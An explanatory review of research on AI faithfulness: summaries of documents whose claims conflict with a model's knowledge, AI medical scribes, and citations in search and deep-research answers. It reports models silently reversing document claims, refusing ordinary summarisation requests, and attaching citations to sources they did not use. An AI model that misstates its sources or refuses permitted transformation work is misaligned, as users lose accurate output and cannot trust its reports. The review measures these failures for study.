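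Four checkpoints did worse with the instruction, one of them by a negligible 0.3 points. The largest fall was in Google's Gemma-3 12B, from 86.7% to 80.1%. On documents expressing prejudice, this model had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. Under the instruction, which forbade opinions, the disclaimers disappeared and the model's rate of faithful reports on these documents fell by 26 points. Dropping the disclaimers would not have lowered the rate, because the reports that remained would still have counted as faithful, so the model must also have begun to alter or withhold the claims themselves.

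Even where the instruction worked well, it did not eliminate silent reversals. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. Told to report only the content, GPT-4o wrote that a study with over 91 experts had found "consistent evidence refuting the claim". In the runs without a system prompt (standing directions placed before the request), GPT-4o reversed 8.7% of conflicting documents when asked plainly and only 0.6% with the instruction. But a user who has given the instruction has even less reason to expect a reversal.

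Models also often fail to ignore a source when told to. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarized a subject from one reliable and one unreliable source and were told to ignore the unreliable one. When the unreliable source was Reddit, it still influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries, depending on the model and the reliable source.

### What a reader could notice

The gap treats all unfaithful summaries alike, but they differ greatly in how easily a reader can detect them. Suppose that a document reports a large study confirming that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. These invented summaries illustrate the seven ways of departing from a plain report:

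| Class | Invented summary | What a reader without the document learns |
|---|---|---|
| Open disclaimer | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Note: this contradicts medical advice.] | The claim, and separately that the model disputes it |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | That there is no summary |
| Appended correction | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. However, sleeping on the back is safer. | The claim and an objection, which may come from the document or the model |
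| Reframing | This fictional study describes infants sleeping on their stomachs. | That the document is apparently fiction |
| Relabelling | A large study falsely claimed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | That somebody considers the claim false, perhaps the document's author |
| Hedging | A large study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | That the finding is apparently tentative |
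| Reversal | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | Nothing unusual |

Refusals and open disclaimers are visible to anyone. An appended correction shows the reader that there is a disagreement, but not whose it is. Zahraei and colleagues also describe hedging as visible, because the claim still appears in the summary. But a reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether the word "claims" reflects caution in the document or doubt added by the model, and relabelling has the same problem.

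When the reader has the document at hand, a reversal becomes one of the easiest errors to find, because it contradicts a conclusion that the template repeats in three places. Hedging is easier to miss because it may rest on a single verb. But the reader has no reason to check a reversed sentence, because it is usually true of the world and agrees with what an informed reader already thinks. It therefore looks more trustworthy than an accurate summary would.

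Tulu-3 70B after preference training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same gap, 31.2 and 32.3 points, but they fail in very different ways. The percentages for the 386 conflicting documents on safety topics correspond to these counts:

| | Tulu-3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the claim, with or without a disclaimer | 140 | 162 |
| Refused | 0 | 180 |
| Silently reversed the claim | 181 | 5 |
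| Departed from it in another way | 65 | 39 |

Tulu's summaries would leave a reader believing the opposite of what nearly half of these documents state, while Claude's would do so for five documents. About four fifths of Claude's failures are refusals, which leave the user without a summary but do not mislead anyone. Both models are unfaithful to most of these documents by the study's definition, but Claude's output is far easier to check.

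The subject of the documents explains much of Claude's results. Claude was faithful to 87.5% of the documents with medical or scientific misinformation but only 25.2% of those expressing prejudice, so nearly all of its refusals must involve prejudice. Tulu was faithful to 46.2% of the misinformation documents. A researcher collecting false medical claims would therefore do much better with Claude than one would expect from the similar gaps.

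### How far the results carry over

Zahraei and colleagues deliberately made their invented documents sound as credible as possible, and real falsehoods are seldom presented that way. They also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, most of them about 40 words long. Only two of the 4,592 responses were silent reversals. When the models received the plain request, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were still unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. Reasoning before summarizing lowered this rate for all seven models, although it had usually raised it for the invented documents.

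The hedging rate for real posts is hard to interpret because the posts have no counterparts that agree with what the model has learned. Under the judge's rules, phrases such as "according to the document" count as hedging, but many readers would consider "the author claims" careful attribution in a summary of an anonymous post. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the hedging is related to the claim being false.

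The judge, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, appears reliable at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. On a sample of 100 summaries, its verdict always matched the majority of five human annotators. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%, which matters for the smallest gaps but not for gaps of 20 or 30 points. The sample came from only one model's outputs, however, and the judge may do worse on others.

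The models are also no longer current. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers ran the commercial models in May 2026. They tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the tests of other output formats, but excluded both because the outputs were empty or unusable. The sizes of the gaps may not hold for newer models, but users can't assume the problem has gone away, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, had the largest gap with the plain request.

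### Whether a model should repeat a dangerous falsehood

One reason to interfere with such documents is that people often read a one-sentence summary without its source. A parent who read that a major study had confirmed that stomach sleeping is safe for babies might put their baby to sleep that way. Another reason is that models can be too compliant. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that they produced medical misinformation on request even when they had the knowledge to recognise the request as mistaken.

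Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where the user asks what a document says. They accept that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach. They argue that when a model reports a document's content, an open disclaimer warns the reader while keeping the source's claim intact. Gemma-3 27B responded this way to 24.4% of the conflicting documents on the safety topics, so existing models can do this.

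Developers' published rules take a similar position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars models from producing certain content but allows exceptions for transforming user-supplied material. When local law requires an omission, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector" that makes clear when it is not helping. Claude met that standard in its 180 refusals but not in its five reversals.

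A disclaimer works only if the reader notices it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when models correct a user's false statement, they often obscure the correction by mixing it with agreement. A separate bracketed note after the summary should be harder to miss, but someone copying the summary into a report can still delete it. Some formats have no room for a note. This is a particular problem for the data plumbing that the Oxford authors favour, because a database field that accepts only one value cannot also hold a note disputing it.

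## Medical notes written from recorded consultations

Doctors write a note after almost every consultation, and many now use an *AI scribe*, a program that records the conversation and drafts a structured note from it. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly a third of American medical groups said they were using one by early 2024. Drafting the note is a transformation task because the draft should contain only what came up in the consultation. But the source is a conversation rather than a vetted text, and the program usually needs two steps to turn it into a note.

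### From speech to transcript to note

Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note with sections such as history, examination and plan. Suppose a patient says that she takes fifteen milligrams of a drug and the transcript has fifty. A note that gives fifty milligrams is faithful to the transcript, so comparing the two will not reveal the error. To find it, a reviewer needs the recording or somebody who remembers the conversation.

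Anderson and colleagues tested the whole process from recording to note by playing 14 simulated consultations to five scribes. Four of the scribes produced transcripts, which the researchers compared with transcripts by professional human transcribers. The scribes' transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors that could affect the note. Two scribes averaged between six and seven per transcript, and the other two averaged more than twenty. About a fifth of these errors reached the note, or roughly three per note.

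Some of the other errors probably did no harm because the note left out the passages containing them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model also compensates for some of them, presumably by using the context. This is good for the patient but makes the note harder to check. If the transcript has the wrong drug and the model restores the right one, a reviewer who has only the transcript would mark the correct drug as an error.

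When a patient and doctor need an interpreter, interpreting adds another step where errors can enter the notes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. Of the two AI scribes tested, one reproduced 11 of the errors in its notes and the other reproduced 12. Errors in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes far more often than errors in interpreting the doctor's.

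In one scene, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools. A doctor who spoke only English could listen to the whole recording and find nothing wrong, because the question and the answer are both there. Rabotin and colleagues had no raw transcripts from either scribe, so they could not tell whether the speech recognition or the language model caused a given error.

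### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognition systems have long got words wrong, but newer ones can also invent whole sentences. The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a system that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings of interviews, some with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed the recordings in April 2023 and again in May, then checked by hand the places where the two transcripts differed, because invented text tended to change between runs.

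Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, since the method misses inventions that were the same both times. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because they added violence or a false medical condition. One speaker mentioned falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added, "but I didn't take any medication, I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Speakers with aphasia, whose speech contains longer pauses, had invented text in 1.7% of their recordings, against 1.2% for other speakers. Consultations also contain pauses, for instance while a doctor examines a patient.

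These rates are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text for only 12 of them. Five rival companies' services invented nothing on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the rivals because it used recordings on which Whisper was already known to fail.

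The same group's later audit, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids this bias by testing six services on a new selection of recordings. It again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of recordings. But the transcripts date from October 2023, before the update, so the audit doesn't show how current products perform. Mei and colleagues also cite press reports that doctors had used Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, for more than seven million visits.

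More recent tests suggest that the problem persists and also affects models other than Whisper. They use recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% on a different collection and reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four models from other developers produced text for between 25% and 36% of files that should have produced none. These figures are not estimates of how often a scribe will invent something in a real consultation, which consists mostly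 of speech.

The usual measure of transcript quality does little to expose such errors. The *word error rate* compares a transcript with a correct one:

> word error rate = (substituted words + inserted words + deleted words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Word error rate counts every word equally, so in a consultation of 2,000 words, one wrong drug name adds 0.05 percentage points, the same as a wrong "the". *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) proposes a separate error rate for a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. This would expose a swapped drug, but calculating it still requires a correct transcript, which a working clinic does not have.

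### Unsupported sentences and omissions in the notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the step from transcript to note. The researchers ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, and had GPT-4 write most of the notes. Nearly all the consultations were mock visits to a family doctor. The transcripts were ready-made, so the study does not cover speech recognition errors.

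Fifty doctors checked the notes, two doctors to each note. They searched the transcript for evidence supporting each sentence of the note, and marked the sentence as a hallucination if they found none. They then marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

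| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences in the notes | 12,999 | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omitted sentences from the transcripts | 49,590 | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

There were nine omissions for every unsupported sentence. The omission percentage is only a little more than twice the other because the two have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues stress that unsupported sentences were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% for omissions), but the notes still had more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported sentences.

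Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 82 were fabrications and 56 denied something relevant in the transcript. The remaining 53 mixed up unrelated topics or proposed a cause that nobody in the consultation had given.

The average note had 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about a third of the notes would contain at least one unsupported sentence. The low rate per sentence therefore does not mean that most of the risk has gone. The pooled rates also do not describe any one product, since they combine good prompts with bad ones, and the total of 450 notes appears to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies of medical summaries, and this study's rate is the lowest of these.

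Changing the prompt made a large difference. These are the counts for 25 notes each:

| Experiment | Unsupported sentences | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 9 (4 major) | 24 | 114 |
| 5: list the facts first, then write the note | 54 (25 major) | 47 | 188 |
| 8: structured prompt with a revised template and style rules | 1 major, plus minor ones | 10 | 74 |
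| 6: output in fixed database fields | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: fixed fields with revised instructions | 3 (2 major) | 0 | 54 |

The result of Experiment 5 is striking because extracting the facts first sounds like a precaution. But it also puts another step between the transcript and the note, since the model writes the note from its own list of facts. The fall in major omissions from 61 to 0 is too large to be chance, but the fall in major unsupported sentences from 4 to 1 could be. The researchers also compared prompts on the same transcripts they used to improve them, so the best prompts may do worse on new consultations.

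Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can bring a model's error rates below those of human note-takers. In their comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more unsupported statements than the model's but fewer omissions. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from the company's product.

### Finding an addition and finding an omission

Suppose that a patient tells a doctor:

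> I've had a dry cough for three weeks. It's worst at night, and my wife has moved into the spare room. I haven't had a fever. I gave up smoking fifteen years ago. My usual doctor started me on ramipril in the spring, for my blood pressure. Apart from that it's been a good year, and we've finally finished the garden.

The doctor orders a chest X-ray and asks the patient to come back in two weeks. The scribe drafts this note:

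> Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night. No fever or weight loss. Stopped smoking 15 years ago. Chest X-ray ordered. Review in two weeks.

The addition is "weight loss", which nobody mentioned. A reviewer can usually check this by searching the transcript for "weight" and a few related words, although proving that the subject never arose requires reading the whole transcript.

The note omits ramipril, a drug that often causes a dry cough, and nothing in the note shows that it is missing. To find the omission, the reviewer has to read the transcript from the beginning and decide whether each sentence belongs in the note. Unlike the spare room and the garden, the ramipril does belong there, but only a reviewer who knows about this side effect will see how much it matters.

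In Asgari and colleagues' study, checking for unsupported sentences meant examining 29 sentences per note, while checking for omissions meant examining 110 sentences of transcript and judging the relevance of each. Their software also highlighted the closest match in the other document. A doctor without such a tool, or without a transcript, has to notice omissions from memory, which Anderson and colleagues describe as requiring "both recognition and recall of missing encounter details".

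A fixed template can make some omissions easier to find. If the note must have a heading for current medication, the scribe has to write something under it, and a reviewer can check an entry such as "none mentioned" against the recording. This works only for the kinds of information that the template's designer foresaw.

### Tests by health services and doctors' edits

Ontario's purchasing agency tested AI scribes before approving 20 suppliers for use by the province's doctors. It sent every supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 approved scribes fabricated information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Seventeen missed key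 details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

Two recordings are too few to give an error rate for any one scribe. The suppliers also ran the test themselves, so they could have made several attempts and submitted the best notes. They did sign a statement that the notes were unedited. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation, with no minimum score.

The responsible minister replied that "doctors make any final decisions on prescribing medications" (CP24, 2026). That defence depends on doctors finding the errors. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding that requirement.

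*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of its drafts. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%.

The physicians judged drafts of their own consultations, typically about four hours later, without checking them against a recording, so they couldn't count anything that both they and the scribe had missed. Anderson and colleagues graded notes against a list of key items prepared from the recordings and found about a dozen omissions per note. The studies used different scribes and definitions, so their results are only roughly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that physicians working from memory overlook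 many omissions.

The supplier's editing data covered 960 of the Davis notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted. The data don't show whether an unedited note was correct or the physician signed it without reading it. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, probably because their editing habits differed as well as the quality of the drafts.

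When doctors do edit, they mostly change the medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from another Californian hospital. Forty per cent of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. One doctor changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Doctors do catch real errors, but the sample contains only edited notes, so it cannot show how many they missed.

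Notes written without a scribe have faults too. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the scribe's notes slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83) but higher for thoroughness (4.56, against 3.94). A clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe needs that comparison, but it matters less to a doctor reviewing a draft, who needs to know what is wrong with that particular note.

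### When the recording is gone

Deleting the recording leaves nothing to check the transcript against. It also rules out Koenecke and colleagues' method of transcribing the audio twice and comparing the results. If the transcript is kept, the note can still be checked against it, but any misheard dose or invented sentence in the transcript will look like part of the original conversation. If the transcript is deleted too, the note can be checked only against the doctor's memory, which the next doctor to treat the patient won't have.

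Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies compare notes with recorded transcripts. This would reveal omitted details that physicians had forgotten, but researchers would need the audio to find transcription errors.

Clinics have good reasons not to keep recordings of private conversations indefinitely. The Auditor General of Ontario describes a hospital where, in 2024, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A clinic could limit the risk by keeping most recordings only until the doctor has signed the note. It could keep a small random sample for longer so that auditors can measure error rates. The doctor could replay a doubtful passage before signing, but a patient who disputed the note a year later would usually have no recording to compare it with.

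Even a complete audio recording leaves out some of what a medical note should include. *Beyond human ears* points out that scribes working from audio cannot capture body language or visible distress. A doctor who noticed that a patient was limping should add it to the note, but anyone who later checked the note against the recording would find no support for it.

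## Answers and reports with citations

Unlike a medical note whose recording is gone, an answer with citations can be compared with its sources, because each link should lead to a page that anyone can open. A *grounded system* is a program that answers from documents it retrieves or receives, usually with citations. Examples are ChatGPT with web search, the AI Overviews above Google's search results, and "deep research" tools, which run many searches and then write a long report. Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted a person to vet the source before the model used it. In these examples, the software picks the sources, and the user sees them only after reading the answer, if at all.

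### How a citation gets into an answer

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, traced how chatbots search the web in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The model decides whether to search. If it searches, it turns the request into a few short queries, and a search engine returns pages, on average about 14 per request for DeepSeek and 43 for ChatGPT. The software adds text from these pages to the model's prompt. The model may then search again or write its answer, inserting markers that appear as links. In most systems, the model predicts these markers just as it predicts the rest of the text, so nothing ensures that the linked page contains the claim.

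Deep research tools divide the work among several models. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source tools with similar designs. A "searcher" condenses the retrieved pages, a "researcher" turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The model that writes the final sentence may therefore cite a page it has seen only in another model's notes.

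A citation can go wrong in four ways. Suppose that an answer states that a city's new bus lanes cut journey times by 12%, and links to a page:

| Test | Question | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there a page at this address? | The address leads nowhere and never did |
| Topic | Is the page about the same subject? | The page is about a bus manufacturer |
| Support | Does the page state the claim or plainly entail it? | The page is the council's report on the lanes, but it gives no journey times |
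| Use | Did the model take the claim from this page? | The report gives 12%, but the model took the figure from a newspaper and linked to the report |

A reader can check that a cited page exists by clicking the link, and that it is on topic by glancing at it. To check that the page supports the claim, the reader has to find the relevant passage, or read the whole page to establish that there isn't one. Reading the page can't show whether the model used it. *Citation accuracy* is the share of cited claims that the cited page supports, so it measures only support.

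### Existence and topic

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted a web address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed. By this definition, ten models that were current in 2024 and 2025 invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Between 5% and 18% failed to load, including real pages that had since disappeared. Google's deep research tool had the highest rate of invention, 13.3%. OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, perhaps because it restricts links to pages it has visited, though Rao and colleagues could not confirm this.

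Software can easily check whether a cited page exists. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links and let them replace any bad links, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visits. In the more recent data from Amani and colleagues, only 1% to 2% of cited addresses were invented.

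A link checker accepts a citation to any real page, even an irrelevant one. *BizSage* (2026) compares the citations in 20 literature surveys from each of several research tools. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's genuine citations came from unrelated fields. The comparison accompanies the launch of a rival tool, so its choice of competitors and topics may not have been neutral.

A page can be on the right topic and still not support the claim it is cited for. This is likely because many systems search for text that resembles the query. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a paper showing that a treatment works and a paper showing that it fails mention the same treatment and symptoms, so a search for one tends to return both, and the writing model then has to tell them apart.

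### From the first large audit to the 2026 one

Liu, Zhang and Liang published the first large audit of support, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, in 2023. They had people judge the answers of four search engines to 1,450 queries, and introduced two measures that later audits still use:

> citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ sentences that need support
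>
> citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

A sentence with no citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged. Recall averaged 51.5%, ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and precision averaged 74.5%. Answers that people rated more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations, so a reader could not judge the citations by the quality of the writing.

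Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models in May 2026, with 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. It tested whether each link worked, and a judge model then ruled on topic and support. This selection shows the range:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
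|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but among the leading commercial models, the cited pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who checks only that a few links lead to real, relevant pages therefore learns little about whether the claims are right. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 20 points below Opus 4.5.

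Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are requests to search or to open a page. The share of supported claims fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

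Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models can find relevant pages at any depth but mix up their contents when there are too many pages. This is plausible and fits Claude's steady decline. GPT-5.4's decline is less regular, with most of it between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150.

The number of citations behind each percentage is unpublished and may be small. For example, 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and with so few citations the starting point could easily be ten points too high or too low. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower in the main audit than at any depth in this experiment, so something besides the number of tool calls affects the scores.

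### How the scoring rules affect the result

Some of the failures may come from the audit's rules. For the topic test, the judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the support test had the same limit, but in their outline of the procedure, both tests receive the same stored page text. If the limit applied to both, any claim taken from later in a long page would have counted as unsupported.

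Another rule assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Take this invented passage:

> Rents rose last year. Many tenants moved away. The council now plans 400 new flats [link to the council's plan].

If the plan mentions only the flats, the audit records one supported claim and two failures. The failures reflect a real defect in the passage because readers cannot tell that the link may cover only the last sentence, and the other two sentences have no usable source.

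The audit also tests each cited page separately. A sentence that combines facts from two pages and cites both can fail on both citations, even though the pages together fully support it. Reports built from more searches probably contain more such sentences, so this rule could explain part of the decline as the number of searches grows.

The judge had to answer yes or no, and "uncertain" counted as no, along with contradicted and absent. This makes the results look worse, but a claim also passed if it was merely "consistent" with the page, which makes them look better. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge, but did not publish how often it agreed with people.

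These rules make the absolute levels uncertain. They affect comparisons between models less, though a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph loses more under the passage rule than one that links every sentence. The comparisons may also rest on fewer than the stated 130 questions. The audit reports the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report, and some of these shares, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions, while all of them are possible with 30 or a multiple of 30.

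### Two verifiers, two failure rates

An audit of Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes Reddit comments and quotes some of them with links, shows how much a result can depend on the verifier. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) used two automatic verifiers to check 2,000 claims from the tool's answers for support: MiniCheck, a model built for this task, and GPT-4o-mini, prompted to do it. Both received the comments that the answer quoted, those it listed without quoting, and the eight most similar comments from the rest of the retrieved discussions.

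MiniCheck found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. They agreed on only 8.7%. In numbers of claims:

| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 174 | 402 |
| MiniCheck: supported | 46 | 1,378 |

GPT-4o-mini accepted 402 of the 576 claims that MiniCheck rejected. Goyal and colleagues conclude that these measurements cannot establish the true error rate. It could be below the 8.7% of claims that both verifiers rejected, because both may reject the same good claim, for instance when the answer paraphrases heavily. It could also be above the 31.1% that at least one rejected, because both may miss the same error.

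As with the FACTS judges, a verifier's own errors distort the rate it reports:

> reported rate = true rate × share of unsupported claims caught + (1 − true rate) × share of supported claims wrongly rejected

MiniCheck has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on a standard collection of test cases. If it catches 77.4% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 22.6% of supported ones, the reported 28.8% corresponds to a true rate of unsupported claims of about 11%. If it instead catches 64.8% and wrongly rejects 10%, its balanced accuracy is the same, but the true rate is about 34%.

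Every audit that relies on one judge model has this problem, including that of Onweller and colleagues. To correct for it, a reader needs both of the judge's error rates, measured against people's judgments on the same kind of text. Comparisons made with the same judge are more reliable. For example, both Reddit verifiers found the highest rate of unsupported claims in answers about finance, at 37.5% and 13.5%. A judge may still be stricter with one model's style than another's, as Vectara's detector may be with summaries.

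### Why other audits give other numbers

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) reached a much more favourable result. They collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 by entering popular searches into Google, and divided them into 98,020 claims. Only 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages did not address 7.0%, and they contradicted or gave conflicting evidence on another 4.1% (figures are rounded). One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another named a Coachella ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned.

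The verifier's verdicts in this audit matched people's in 98 of 100 cases, including all 60 in which it had found a fault. The error rate may be slightly too high, because Xu and colleagues could not read posts on YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which the overviews often cited. A claim whose only source was such a post could count as unsupported.

An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), was far less favourable. It found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search and deep research tools. In Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of statements had no support in the listed sources. The 97.5% figure in particular should be treated with caution, because the judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with people's and about 15% of pages would not load.

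The audits differ in what they accept as evidence for a claim, and this explains part of the spread:

| Audit | Where the support may come from | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | The one cited page under test | 39% to 77% for leading models |
| Amani and colleagues | The citation directly after the claim | 30% to 46% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | The sentence's own citations | 7.1%, 28.5% and 58.7% for three tools |
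| Xu and colleagues | Any page cited in the overview | 89.0% |
| Goyal and colleagues | Any quoted, listed or similar retrieved comment | 71.2% or 89.0%, depending on the verifier |

The two audits that accept support from anywhere in the sources have the highest figures, as one would expect, but the audits also differ in their systems and questions, so the table does not isolate this effect. The broad measure suits readers willing to read every source. A typical AI Overview cites eight pages, and a reader may have to search them all to confirm one claim. For readers who check only the nearest link, the narrow measure is more suitable.

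Results also vary between runs. When Goyal and colleagues asked Reddit Answers the same question twice within hours, it retrieved an identical set of posts only 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities, and 24.6% for small ones. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticises earlier citation studies for ignoring this variation. A colleague who repeats a question to verify an answer may therefore receive different sources.

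### Whether the model used the page

Amani and colleagues come closest to testing how commercial products use sources. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages the system had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page, and they suggest that these claims came from the model's training. In ChatGPT's answers, claims without support in any retrieved page scored lowest for factual accuracy, at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the attached citation supported.

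These figures show whether sources support a claim, but not whether the model took the claim from them. A model may write a well-known date from memory while ten retrieved pages happen to contain it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term "post-rationalization" for adding a fitting citation to a claim the model would have made anyway. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were to documents the model had not relied on.

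Researchers can examine open-source tools more closely because they can log what each model received. Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences with these logs and classified the errors. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the model's input supported it. Other sentences matched the input but relied on uncited notes, carried no citation, or cited too few of the pages they drew on. In AI-Q, a tool from the chip company Nvidia, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. Another tool, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the numbers of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

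A failed citation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false or invented. The Oxford method requires readers to remove every claim that the linked page does not support. This makes the text safer but less complete, because it also removes many claims that the system took correctly from another page.

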